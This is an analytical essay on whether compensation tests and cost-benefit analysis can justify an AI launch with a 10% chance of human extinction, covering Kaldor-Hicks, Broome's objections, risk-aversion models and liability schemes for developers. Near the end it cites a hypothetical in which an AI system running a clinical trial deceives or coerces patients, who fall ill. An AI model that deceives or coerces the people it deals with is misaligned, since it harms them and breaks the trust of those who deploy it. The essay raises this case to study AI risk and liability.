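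### What Kaldor and Hicks proposed

In 1846 Britain repealed the Corn Laws, which had restricted imports of grain. Bread became cheaper and landowners lost income. In 1938 the economist Roy Harrod argued that we can say the community as a whole gained from the repeal only if we treat everyone affected as equal in some sense. His colleague Lionel Robbins thought economists had no justification for doing that, as the encyclopedia entry *Welfare Economics* explains.

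In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, Hicks (1939) compared the problem to taking a temperature with a huge number of thermometers that all work on different principles. If economists couldn't combine the readings, they apparently couldn't recommend any policy that hurt anyone, which Hicks called "rather a dreadful thing to have to accept".

Nicholas Kaldor had proposed a solution earlier that year. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* quotes his argument that an economist need only show that the rest of the community would still be better off after fully compensating everyone who suffered. Kaldor thought that whether to actually pay the landlords was a political question, on which economists had no special authority, so the test requires only that compensation be possible.

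Hicks agreed, and hoped that separating efficiency from distribution would give efficient reforms a fairer chance. But he also wanted economists to consider each reform together with some scheme for compensating the losers, and complained that progress without compensation had "accumulated a roll of victims".

Hicks's name is also attached to a different test, which the economist Lozada sets beside Kaldor's. In their exact forms, they are:

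- **Kaldor's version:** adopt a change if, once it has happened, some further transfer could leave nobody worse off than at the start and somebody better off.
- **Hicks's version:** reject a change if, without it, some transfer could leave nobody worse off than the change would and somebody better off. In other words, the losers must not be able to bribe the winners to forgo it.

The two versions can disagree. Suppose a workshop makes coats for Adam and blankets for Eve, and is considering a new plan.

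| | Adam receives | Eve receives |
|---|---|---|
| Old plan | Two coats | One blanket |
| New plan | One coat | Two blankets |

Adam and Eve would each rather have a coat and a blanket than two of either. If they could each have only one item, Adam would choose a coat and Eve a blanket.

The new plan passes Kaldor's version, because Eve could give Adam her spare blanket. She would have one blanket, as under the old plan, and he would have one of each, which he prefers to two coats. But it fails Hicks's version, because if the workshop kept the old plan, Adam could give Eve his spare coat. He would have one coat, as under the new plan, and she would have one of each, which she prefers to two blankets.

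Adam's gift also means that a switch from the new plan back to the old one passes Kaldor's version. By this test, each plan is therefore better than the other, which is a contradiction. Tibor Scitovsky discovered this kind of reversal in 1941 and proposed that a change should count as an improvement only if it passes Kaldor's version and the reverse change does not, which in effect requires it to pass both versions. In 1955 Terence Gorman showed that even this stricter test can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

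### Success and failure in the running example

If the project in the running example succeeds and triples everyone's consumption, it passes every version of the test. Everyone gains, so nobody needs compensation and nobody would pay to have the old world back. Scitovsky's reversal can't occur either, because no redistribution of the old world's goods would give everyone three times as much.

If the project kills everyone, it fails Kaldor's version of the test for three reasons, each sufficient on its own. There is no winner to make a payment, no loser alive to receive it, and nothing to pay with, since the surviving factories and banks are of no use to anyone. The project also fails Hicks's version, because everyone would have been alive and better off without it, and nobody would have needed a bribe to give it up.

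Kaldor wrote about compensating all those who suffer as a result of a reform, and that has to include the people it kills. If the test counted only the people alive after a change, extinction would pass, because nobody would be left to be worse off. A project could also pass by killing half of humanity and dividing their property among the rest.

A project passes a compensation test if the winners could compensate the losers, which is possible only if both live in the same world. Here the same eight billion people win in one possible future and lose in the other, and no payment can be made between the two. A developer who argues that a 90% chance of passing is good enough has therefore not shown that the gamble as a whole passes. A single verdict on the whole gamble would have to depend on how large a payment people would require before the outcome is known.

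Unlike extinction, a disaster with survivors leaves people who can pay compensation and people who can receive it. Suppose a dam makes a region $10 billion richer, then bursts, killing 200 people and destroying $1 billion worth of homes. The winners still have $9 billion after paying for the homes. They can pay the hospital bills of the injured and support the children of the dead, and a court can force them to if they refuse.

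According to the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture, economists mostly study recessions, wars and other shocks from which people recover. The lecture multiplies people's wellbeing in each period by a survival term, which is one while humanity exists and zero afterwards, and adds up the results. Consumption falls for a while after a dam bursts and then recovers, but after extinction every term in the sum is zero.

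### Broome on exploiting ignorance

But even the dam's owners can't compensate the 200 people who died. Broome (1978) argued in *Trying to Value a Life* that this is a problem for applying the compensation test to any project that kills people.

Broome considered the test in its strongest form, in which the winners actually compensate the losers. Suppose we ask someone how much money he would accept to be killed immediately, with no opportunity to leave it to anyone. No finite sum would be enough, because he could not use the money once dead. The cost of his death, measured by the compensation he would need, is therefore infinite, so a project certain to kill one person will fail the test even if it spares millions of others great suffering. Broome thought it obviously wrong to reject every such project.

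The economist E. J. Mishan had tried to avoid this conclusion by pricing the risk of death instead of death itself, as regulators do when they use the value of a statistical life. Governments seldom know whom a new project will kill, so they can add up the modest sums people would accept for a small extra risk and get a finite total.

Broome replied that this only takes advantage of people's ignorance about who will die. He gave several examples:

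- A computer has put the names of the people who will die in a sealed box. If anyone opened the box, the project would fail by an infinite margin. As long as it stays shut, the project can pass.
- A government plans to close the only treatment centre for a rare and fatal disease. It already knows who has the disease but hasn't told them, so it can compensate everyone cheaply for a small risk of having it.
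- One project will kill a single known person, and another will kill a thousand unknown people. On Mishan's method, the second is better.
- People may ignore a one-in-ten-million chance of death and ask nothing for it. A country of fifty million could then kill five people at random and record no cost.

In each case, some particular people will die, and they accept a small payment only because they don't know they are the ones. If they knew, they would refuse any sum. The government may not know their names, but it knows that somebody will die and that no sum would be enough for that person. Broome concluded that the ex post valuation is correct, because the ex ante valuation measures only the expectations a project creates.

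Broome left open the possibility that a fatal project could be justified. If a project passes the test and the winners compensate the losers, it is good. If it fails, we learn only that somebody will lose, and the gains to other people might still justify that loss. He compared measuring death in money to measuring large financial losses in roses. No number of roses could make up for some of those losses, but that shows only that roses are a poor measure, and the losses might still be worth bearing.

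### The replies to Broome

The economists James Buchanan and Roger Faith answered in 1979 that one project is better than another by Pareto's standard only if everyone affected would choose it. Usher (1985), in *The Value of Life for Decision Making in the Public Sector*, quotes their reply and agrees with it. On this view, the only test is whether everyone accepts the risk and the payment beforehand, so it doesn't matter that the victim would refuse once he knew his fate.

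Insurance makes their reply more plausible, because it shows that a bargain made in ignorance is not always unfair. If everyone knew whose house would burn down next year, nobody could buy fire insurance at a reasonable price. People can share the risk only because they don't know, and an insurer who sells them a policy isn't tricking them.

But Buchanan and Faith's reply would be of little help to an AI developer. The original test requires only that winners be able to compensate losers. Their reply replaces it with a test that requires everyone's acceptance, and no developer could get all eight billion people to accept anything.

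Jones-Lee (1979) also replied to Broome, in *Trying to value a life: Why Broome does not sweep clean*. He still valued risks in advance, but did not think people would sell safety at a constant price however much of it they gave up. *Murdering Statistical Lives . . . ?* (Linnerooth, 1982) credits him with the idea of a maximum acceptable risk, a chance of death short of certainty above which no payment would be enough.

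Linnerooth took a position between Broome and his critics. She agreed that money is a misleading measure of the loss when someone is likely to die, because it is worthless to a dying person except as a legacy. But she thought it legitimate to value small risks in advance, since a person who will almost certainly survive can expect to spend the money.

This seems a sensible compromise for pollution or road safety, but it is much less help with a 10% chance of death.

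In a later lecture, *How to value a person's life*, Broome (2022) described this as a measuring rod that keeps changing length. He thought economists had turned to small risks to rescue the compensation test, when they should have accepted that it was a bad way to value deaths.

### When everyone is in the box

Broome's sealed box contains the names of some people and not others. In the running example, it would contain either eight billion names or none. If it had none, everyone would welcome the project without payment, and if it had eight billion, everyone would refuse any sum. There is no one who is certain to die and accepts a small payment because he doesn't know it.

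So Broome's main complaint doesn't directly apply. When a government approves one of the projects Broome describes, it knows the project would fail the test once the victims were identified. The AI project has a 90% chance of passing even after everyone learns the result.

This can't mean that the AI project is easier to justify than a dam that will certainly kill ten unidentified workers. The dam is certain to fail an ex post compensation test and the AI project has only a 10% chance of failing one, but the expected number of deaths is ten for the dam and 800 million for the AI project. The comparison supports Broome's view that failing the test doesn't tell us how bad a project is. The two failures also differ because the dam's benefits to everyone else may outweigh the ten deaths, whereas an AI that kills everyone leaves no survivors to benefit.

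Broome's objection to exploiting ignorance that somebody could remove still applies to extinction. A finished AI system may already have a fatal flaw or be free of one, just as the names are already in the box before anyone opens it. If another year of testing would settle the matter, a developer who launches now, while people still think the risk is 10%, benefits from their ignorance. A developer who has seen alarming test results and kept them quiet is in the same position as the government that knows who has the disease.

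Broome went further and said it was hardly relevant whether anyone could remove the ignorance. That is harder to accept, because people have to decide with the evidence they can get, and a developer who has run every useful test isn't taking advantage of anyone just because the future is uncertain.

The other part of Broome's argument is that money can't compensate the dead, and extinction strengthens this part. Broome assumed for simplicity that the victim couldn't leave money to anyone. Most people can, and a poor father might accept death if it made his daughters secure for life. After extinction nobody would be left to inherit, so Broome's assumption would be true of everyone.

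### Whether gains and losses even out

In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency relied on the Kaldor-Hicks test to justify its estimate of the harm done by carbon emissions, which counts one Swiss life about as much as 20 Bangladeshi lives. Broome (2024) replied in *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon* that the test "was discredited 70 years ago". He cited the contradictions Scitovsky and Gorman had found in it, and pointed out that neither Kaldor nor Hicks had given any real argument that a change that passes the test is an improvement.

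He also gave a counterexample. Dives, a rich man, lives in a castle, and the hovel of his poor neighbour Lazarus slightly spoils the view. Dives would pay enough to make Lazarus happy to move to a worse area. Suppose somebody moves Lazarus there and Dives pays nothing. The move passes the test, even though it makes Lazarus's life much worse and only slightly improves Dives's view. An AI project could pass the same way if it made its owners rich enough to compensate everyone who lost a job, even if the owners kept the money.

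Broome adds that in practice, instead of applying the Kaldor-Hicks test, analysts add up what the winners would pay and subtract what the losers would demand, all at current prices. Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that the total can be positive even when the winners couldn't compensate the losers, because large transfers of money would change prices. Those changes may not matter much for a new road, but tripling everyone's consumption would change almost every price in the world.

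A defender can grant most of this and still think cost-benefit analysis is a good routine. You may lose from a new airport but gain from the next railway and the hospital after that. If a government consistently chooses policies whose total gains exceed their losses, most people should gain overall in the long run, without anyone having to work out compensation for each policy.

Suppose each policy is equally likely to make you $300 richer or $100 poorer, regardless of how the others turn out. After 100 policies you can expect to be $10,000 ahead, and the chance that you have lost money overall is less than one in a million.

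The defence is weaker when the same people keep losing. *The Flawed Welfare Foundations of Pro-Free Trade Arguments* (Glick and Lozada, 2025) argues that free trade has often done significant and lasting harm to workers, despite economists' confidence that it brings net benefits. A worker who loses her livelihood at 50 may not live long enough for later policies to make up for it.

With a large extinction risk, the defence fails for everyone at once. Suppose humanity took the running example's gamble repeatedly. Each round would multiply expected consumption by 2.7 (90% of three). After ten rounds, expected consumption would be about 20,000 times what it is now, but the chance that anyone was still alive would be only 35%. After 100 rounds, that chance would be about 1 in 38,000. Expected consumption would keep rising because survivors would be so much richer after each round, even though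 extinction would be by far the most likely result.

Losses even out across a society's decisions only if people who lose from one decision are around to gain from later ones. Somebody killed by a new road doesn't gain from later policies, but her family and neighbours do. Extinction would leave nobody to gain, so a developer couldn't defend its launch by replying that it wants to launch only once and that this is just one of the thousands of decisions societies make.

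An extinction risk as small as the risk of crossing a street would hardly threaten the series of decisions, but with a 10% risk, a single decision is too likely to end it.

### Paying to reduce the risk

Cost-benefit analysis is much more useful for deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the US government should spend far more than it does, even if we care only about people alive today. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, including vaccine research and work on AI safety. They estimate that the package would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and reduce the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

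They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. With a world population below nine billion, and assuming that everyone is equally likely to be among the dead, each American's risk of death would fall by at least 5/9 of 0.1 percentage points, or about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, this would save about 181,500 lives in expectation. At the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses for a statistical life, $7 million, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Even if the benefit arrives only after ten years and is discounted at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion, well above the cost.

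The least well-supported number in this calculation is the 0.1 points, which is a judgment about measures nobody has tried together. Shulman and Thornley consider it conservative and think 0.5 points is a better estimate. Using 0.5 points, a more typical value for a life and a lower discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

Some of Broome's criticisms apply here too, since the calculation depends on what people pay to avoid small risks. But its conclusion doesn't depend much on the Kaldor-Hicks test. The package costs about $1,200 per American, or roughly $2.2 million for each American life it is expected to save, and most reasonable ways of comparing some people's gains with other people's losses would favour spending the money.

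The people who lose from this policy are taxpayers, and money can compensate them. Shulman and Thornley also think voters could accept it, because they would pay little more than is in their own interests. Other economists have reached similar conclusions about AI alone. The Australian Treasury's lecture cites a model by Charles Jones in which, under some assumptions, spending 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

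A developer can't simply reverse Shulman and Thornley's calculation to find the price of a 10% risk. Like the wages for slightly dangerous jobs, their figures are weak evidence about a risk that large. They are also based on what people will pay for more safety, whereas the developer needs to know how much money people would accept in exchange for less safety. A person's wealth limits what she can pay for safety, but not what she may demand before giving it up.

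## How large a payment in advance would have to be

A person's willingness to accept a risk is the smallest payment for which she would agree to bear it. Her willingness to pay is the most she would give up to avoid it. The two amounts should in theory be close for a tiny risk of death, but they differ more as the risk grows.

*Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984) reprints Howard's thought experiment about the smallest acceptable payment. Someone offers you x dollars to swallow a black pill that will kill you instantly and painlessly with probability p. Would you take a one-in-10,000 chance of death for $1,000? Howard assumes you would use the money to buy an annuity, which would slightly increase your consumption in each remaining year. He thought that only the person at risk, or an agent she has appointed, could ethically use such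 a calculation to decide for her.

The payment has to rise faster than the risk, for two reasons. Each extra dollar improves her life less than the one before. She can also enjoy the money only if she survives, which is why Linnerooth calls money and survival complementary goods. A promise of $1,000 next year is worth no more than a guaranteed $900 to someone who has a 10% chance of dying before then and nobody to leave money to. A more dangerous pill makes each promised dollar worth less to her, so she needs more dollars.

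### The smallest payment that is enough

Let u(c) be how good a year of life is for someone who consumes c. Set death at zero and today's consumption at 1. Without the project, each remaining year is worth u(1) to her. With it, she has a chance 1 − p of living on at u(c) a year and a chance p of getting nothing. If a survivor would live equally long either way, the number of years cancels out, and she should accept when

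(1 − p) · u(c) ≥ u(1).

To use this condition we need a value for u(1). Jones (2023) derives one in *The A.I. Dilemma* from the $10 million that American regulators put on a statistical life. A 40-year-old might have 40 years left, so each year is worth $250,000, or about six times an average American's annual consumption of $40,000. We can set u(1) = 6, in units where 1% more consumption adds about 0.01.

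We also need to know how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with a coefficient of relative risk aversion. When a person's consumption doubles, the value to her of one more dollar falls to a half if the coefficient is 1, to a quarter if it is 2, and to an eighth if it is 3. Imagine three people who consume the same amount, value a year of life equally, and differ only in this coefficient:

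- **Anna** has a coefficient of 1, so u = 6 + ln c. Economists call this log utility.
- **Bruno** has a coefficient of 2, so u = 7 − 1/c.
- **Clara** has a coefficient of 3, so u = 6.5 − 1/(2c²).

Anna's wellbeing keeps rising as she gets richer, though ever more slowly. Bruno and Clara have bounded utility, which means that extra wealth can bring their wellbeing closer to a ceiling but never quite to it. The ceiling is 7 for Bruno and 6.5 for Clara.

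A 10% risk requires u(c) to reach 6/0.9, or 6.67. Anna reaches this level when her consumption is 1.95 times its present level, and Bruno when his has tripled. Clara never reaches it, because 6.67 is above her ceiling. The table gives the multiple of present consumption that each would need for different risks.

| Risk of death | Anna | Bruno | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
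| 5% | 1.37 | 1.46 | 1.65 |
| 10% | 1.95 | 3 | No sum is enough |
| 14% | 2.66 | 43 | No sum is enough |
| One third | 20 | No sum is enough | No sum is enough |

Bruno's limit is a risk of one in seven (14.3%), and Clara's is one in thirteen (7.7%). Some payment would be enough for Anna at any risk short of certain death, but for a 50% risk she would need about 400 times her present consumption.

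Anna, Bruno and Clara would each ask for about 0.06% more consumption to accept a one-in-10,000 risk. On $40,000 a year that is $24, or $960 over 40 years, which is close to the $1,000 that workers get for such a risk. The wages paid for slightly dangerous jobs therefore fit all three equally well. A developer can learn almost nothing from those wages about which of the three it is dealing with, and the payment needed for a 10% risk depends mainly on that.

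Paying people early, so that they can enjoy the money whatever happens, would not get a developer around the ceiling. They would still have to enjoy most of the money after the launch, if they are still alive. Suppose the launch is a year away and Bruno has 40 years left. A 10% chance of losing the last 39 is an expected loss of 0.1 × 39 × 6, or 23.4 units. Unlimited spending in the year before the launch would raise that year from 6 to at most 7, a gain of one unit. To make up for the same loss, Anna would have to consume about 15 billion times her usual amount that year.

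Extinction makes this worse than Howard's pill does. If a billion people each swallowed their own pill with a 10% chance of death, they could agree beforehand that the survivors would share the payments of the dead. A payment of $900 per person would then give each survivor about $1,000. This agreement wouldn't help if a single event killed either everybody or nobody, because there would never be survivors with payments from the dead to share.

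### One person who cannot be paid

In the running example, Anna's prospects rise from 6 to 6.39, so she gains. Bruno's stay at exactly 6, so he is indifferent. Clara's prospects fall to 5.80, and even if the developer offered her the whole output of the successful world, they would only approach 5.85.

A project passes Kaldor's version of the compensation test if the winners could compensate the losers once the change has gone ahead. If we apply the test before anyone knows the outcome, one Clara among eight billion Annas is enough for the project to fail it. This makes the test nearly as demanding as a universal veto, even though it doesn't require Clara's consent.

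There almost certainly are people like her. Wealth can have the same effect as her aversion to risk. A man with Bruno's tastes who consumes five times as much as Bruno is at 6.8 out of 7, and no payment would get him to accept a risk above 2.9%. Jones argues more generally that poor people have more reason than rich people to gamble for higher living standards.

These formulas don't work for people with low incomes, though. Bruno's gives a negative value to the life of anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year, and Clara's does so below about $11,100. Taken literally, they imply that billions of people would be better off dead, which is absurd. We should therefore apply the numbers only to fairly comfortable people in rich countries. A poor farmer might well accept a 10% risk for tripled consumption, but that wouldn't help the developer get Clara's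 consent.

### Why Hicks's version gives the opposite answer

Under Hicks's version, a project passes if the losers could not bribe the winners to give it up. Suppose half the world's people are like Anna and half are like Clara. The project would reduce Clara's prospects to 5.80. She would be equally badly off in a safe world if her consumption fell by about 15%, to 0.85, so that is the most she would pay to stop the project. Anna would need about 47% more consumption than she has now to be as well off without the project as with it. Clara would not pay that much, so the project passes. It would fail only if people like Clara outnumbered people like Anna by more than about three to one.

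No sum could get Clara to accept the project, yet she would pay only 15% to prevent it. Both results follow from the shape of her utility function. In Kaldor's version, she receives money on top of tripled consumption, when more money hardly improves her life, and she can spend it only if she survives. In Hicks's version, she gives up money she needs now, and each further dollar she gives up hurts more than the last.

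The two versions also differ about who has to pay whom, which is the problem of the baseline again. Under Kaldor's, Clara is entitled to her present safety, so the winners would have to compensate her for losing it. Under Hicks's, the project goes ahead unless she can pay to stop it. It is hard to see why a person's claim not to be killed should depend on how much she could pay, and someone with no money could pay nothing. So passing Hicks's version does little to justify the project. The project also fails Scitovsky's stricter test, which requires a change to pass both versions.

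Anna's acceptance is also weaker support than it looks. She would give up 51% of her tripled consumption to remove the 10% risk, so a perfectly safe project that made her only 48% richer would be slightly better for her than the one on offer. She prefers the gamble to no project, but she could still complain bitterly if the developer had skipped safety work it could afford.

### Paying everyone out of what everyone owns

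Governments can often use side payments to make a risky project acceptable to the people it endangers. People who live far from a nuclear plant get its electricity and bear almost none of its risk, so they can pay those who live next door. But everyone is exposed to an extinction-level risk, so whoever pays Clara has to be compensated too.

Payments among humans add up to zero, since one person receives only what another gives up. Suppose AI would double consumption instead of tripling it, again with a 10% risk. Anna needs 1.95 and gets 2, so she can give away 0.05. Bruno needs 3 and gets 2, so he is short by 1. If there are as many people like Anna as like Bruno, no transfer between them can make the project acceptable to both. With tripled consumption, the average need is about 2.5 and there are 3 units per person to share, so everyone could be better off.

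Only new output can compensate everyone, and most of it won't exist until the launch has succeeded. At the rate American workers are paid to accept small risks of death, a 10% risk would cost $1 million per person, or $8 quadrillion for the whole world, which is around 70 years of current world output. That rate is surely too high for most countries, but even a tenth of it would come to seven years of output. The developer could borrow against its future profits, but its lenders would face the same risk as everyone else. They would have to consume less now and would be repaid only if they survived.

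### What the economic models allow

In the simpler of Jones's two models of this choice, society decides how long to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction, a figure he calls "completely made up". Society does best to continue until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss from another 1% risk then equals the gain from another 10% growth.

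With log utility, society should run the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. With a coefficient of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having taken a 4% risk. With a coefficient of 3, the total risk is 2%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society shouldn't start at all, even with log utility. The benefit would justify that risk only if a year of life were worth less than five times consumption, and it is already worth six times. The one-in-three figure therefore depends heavily on the annual risk, which nobody knows.

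Jones's second model has a single moment of danger, as the running example does. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the largest one-off extinction risk that a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing would accept.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
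| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

Bruno would accept a risk of up to 14.3% in exchange for unlimited consumption, twice the risk that Jones's planner would accept with the same coefficient. Jones's planner accepts less because people in that model get steadily richer even without AI, so they have less to gain from it. A developer that compares its project with a world where people get no richer overstates the project's benefits.

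In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) compare a world that grows by 1.75% a year without transformative AI with one that grows by 5% to 40% a year with it. They assume that misaligned AI would kill everyone immediately. At 30% growth, and counting each future year 3% less than the one before, their planner accepts up to a 45% risk of extinction with log utility. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, which they consider realistic, the limit falls to about one in 100,000.

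For the same coefficient, Jones's limit is several thousand times higher. The models' different growth assumptions explain very little of the gap, which comes mainly from how good each model assumes life already is. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people start with about 47,000 times the consumption at which life would be worth nothing. With a coefficient of 2, such people already have more than 99.99% of the wellbeing that any amount of wealth could give them, whereas Bruno has 86%. A year of life would also be worth 47,000 years of consumption, or nearly $2 billion to an average American. Nobody behaves as if that were true, so the one-in-100,000 limit deserves little weight. Their log result is easier to believe, because it values a year of life at only about eleven years of consumption.

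Even with log utility, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The sacrifice comes out of an economy growing at 30% a year, which makes it less extreme than it sounds. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones asks what people should pay out of today's much smaller income. If a life is valued at $10 million, an American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per head. In his main case, where half of a 1% extinction risk is removable and there are ten years to act, society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing the risk. Across ten million simulations with other assumptions, the average was 8.1%, although in a third of them the best amount was zero, usually because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

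These large sums may also be unreliable. Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, calculated that under a standard model, a household with $60,000 in wealth would pay $48,600 to remove a 1% chance of death in the current year. He found this implausible because the household would have to drastically cut its spending on things like housing and food. If the usual figures give odd results at 1%, we shouldn't expect them to be very precise at 10%.

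### Whether there is a ceiling on what wealth can do

Whether a developer could ever pay people enough depends largely on whether those people are more like Anna or Clara. Hammitt reports that estimates of relative risk aversion start at around 1 and many are above 5. In formulas like the ones above, wellbeing has an upper limit whenever the coefficient is over 1, so most of this evidence suggests that people are more like Bruno and Clara than Anna.

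Another kind of evidence is how much more people will pay for safety as they get richer. If income rises by 1%, the value of a statistical life should rise by about 1.2% for Anna, 2.2% for Bruno and 3.2% for Clara. Surveys that compare richer and poorer people usually find increases below 1%, which is too low even for Anna. But studies that follow one population over time find much larger increases. For American workers between 1940 and 1980, the increase was 1.5% to 2%, which is between Anna and Bruno. In the Chinese city of Chengdu between 2005 and 2016, it was 3%, which is close to Clara. Hammitt warns that the link between this measure and risk aversion may not hold when people can change how much they work.

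None of these studies included anyone whose consumption had risen a hundredfold, so they don't show whether there is a ceiling far above present incomes. The running example depends only on whether tripled consumption makes a year of life at least 11% better. It makes Anna's year 18% better, Bruno's 11% and Clara's 7%. A reasonable person's own figure could be close to any of these.

Both views have implications that are hard to accept. Anna would take a 99% risk of extinction for unlimited consumption, and Jones finds this unappealing. Clara would refuse even an 8% risk for unlimited consumption, which may also seem odd if "unlimited" includes things nobody can buy today. A woman who has everything she wants for herself might still want money to save a sister's life. A ceiling based on what people now do with their money could therefore be too low.

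Growiec and Prettner add that the people who run AI companies are probably less averse to risk than average, judging by their past success in business. If so, a developer who relies on his own sense of a fair payment may underestimate what more risk-averse people would require.

### Whether longer life escapes the ceiling

So far a survivor has lived equally long with or without the project. If AI changes that, the number of years no longer cancels out. With L₀ years left without the project and L₁ after a successful launch, the condition becomes

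(1 − p) · L₁ · u(c) ≥ L₀ · u(1).

Clara has 40 years left, and no amount of money would persuade her to accept a 10% risk. But she would accept if the project tripled her consumption and gave her 17 more months of life. If she discounted future years at 3%, she would need about three extra years. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as being "in the same units". However rich Clara is, an extra year is worth about as much to her as any other year, whereas her millionth dollar is worth almost nothing.

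This is why the last column of his table differs so much from the others. He supposes that AI halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. After discounting, the longer life is worth a third more, and that alone justifies a risk of 25%. Extra consumption adds only a few percentage points when the coefficient is 2 or 3. Bostrom's high thresholds also came from gains in life expectancy.

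Longer life is also not subject to the limit on transfers. A dollar that goes to Clara has to come from somebody else, but a cure for cancer can help her without depriving anyone else of it.

Clara's extra 17 months are still not a payment in advance, because the developer can't give them to her before the launch, and if the launch kills her she will never get them. Discounting also puts a ceiling on what extra years are worth, although a much higher one than Clara's ceiling on wealth. The extra years count in the project's favour only if she wouldn't have had them otherwise. Life expectancy has often risen by more than 17 months in a decade without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine, or a safer AI, would give Clara the same extra time, the developer again has only money to offer her.

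Jones gets his most surprising result by giving more weight to the distant future. When AI brings unlimited consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, and the coefficient is 2, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys more of what the planner values. When AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because the planner adds up the benefits of longer lives for countless future people, and the total outweighs a high chance that none of them will exist. But a benefit to someone who may be born in 2500 doesn't compensate Clara, who would have a 9% chance of surviving the launch.

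## Liability and insurance paid before a catastrophe

A driver buys insurance rather than bargaining with Clara before driving past her house, and if the driver hits Clara, the insurer pays. The law allows many risks on the condition that those harmed are compensated, much as Nozick proposed. Having to pay for harm also gives people a reason to be careful. Someone liable for all the harm she caused would take a risk only if she expected to gain more than others lost.

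Victims usually have to prove that whoever injured them was careless. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil gives two exceptions: people who use dynamite or keep pet tigers must pay for the injuries they cause however careful they were, because these activities are uncommon and dangerous even when people do them carefully. Weil wants courts or legislatures to extend this rule, called strict liability, to advanced AI. He explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that the victim of an AI accident in the United States would currently have to identify a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take, and that not building the system doesn't count as one.

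### A debt nobody could collect

Even strict liability costs a developer nothing if everyone dies, because no claimant, court or defendant would be left. It also cannot make a developer pay in full for a loss larger than its assets.

Suppose an AI system has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people, a thousandth of the risk in the running example. If each life is worth $10 million, extinction would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and the expected loss would be $8 trillion. Even if somebody could sue afterwards, a company worth $500 billion could lose at most $500 billion. Its expected liability would be $50 million, less than a hundred-thousandth of the expected harm.

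Insurance raises this limit only a little. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover, the value of 2,000 lives. Judging by companies' finances in mid-2025, he thought large companies like Microsoft could survive a $20 billion bill but many AI startups could not.

Several schemes would therefore make developers pay earlier, or make someone else share the bill.

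| Scheme | Who pays whom | When | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages for near misses | The developer pays people hurt in a smaller accident | After that accident, before any catastrophe | A court's estimate of the catastrophic risk |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer pays an insurer, which pays victims | Premiums before training or release, claims after an accident | The insurer's assessment of the developer |
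| Nuclear-style pool | Insurers, then the whole industry, then the state pay victims | Premiums beforehand, claims after an accident | Proof of the loss |
| No-fault fund | Companies pay a fund, which pays victims | A levy beforehand, claims after an injury | Proof of injury, but not of fault |
| Risk charge | The developer pays the government | Before each training run | Experts' estimates of the risk |

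### Weil's punitive damages

Weil would charge developers for the catastrophes they risk whenever they cause a smaller accident that people survive. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), he imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some of them, and they fall ill and sue. The company presumably thought the system was aligned when it released the system, and was lucky to discover the misalignment through an accident that people survived.

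Ordinary damages would cover the patients' injuries. Weil would add punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. In total, these would equal the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to collect payment. In his example, the system also had a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, so the company owes a millionth of the value of human extinction. At $10 million a life, that is $80 billion. Each plaintiff's share is

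S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A).

Here N is the expected harm that nobody could collect damages for, C_P is the plaintiff's own loss, and C_T is all the harm the company can expect to cause and pay for. E_P measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. E_A is the average of E_P across all injuries. So a patient whom the system deceived would receive more than someone who lost as much through an ordinary software fault.

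The court would estimate N as it looked when the company trained or released the system. The accident wouldn't change the estimate, because the company didn't know about it when making that decision. Weil suggests that experts could test whether a model can carry out particular catastrophic plans and how likely it would be to do so.

### When the company can't pay, or no near miss comes

With a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction, N is $8 trillion. If all near misses are equally serious and relevant, the damages for each are $8 trillion divided by the number of near misses the developer expects.

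| Near misses | Damages for each | Expected payment by a company worth $500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $80 billion | $500 billion |
| 10 | $800 billion | $500 billion |
| 1 | $8 trillion | $500 billion |
| A 10% chance of one | $80 trillion | $50 billion |
| None | No case to award them in | Nothing |

With 100 near misses, the company goes bankrupt at the seventh. In every row, it pays at most a sixteenth of the expected loss.

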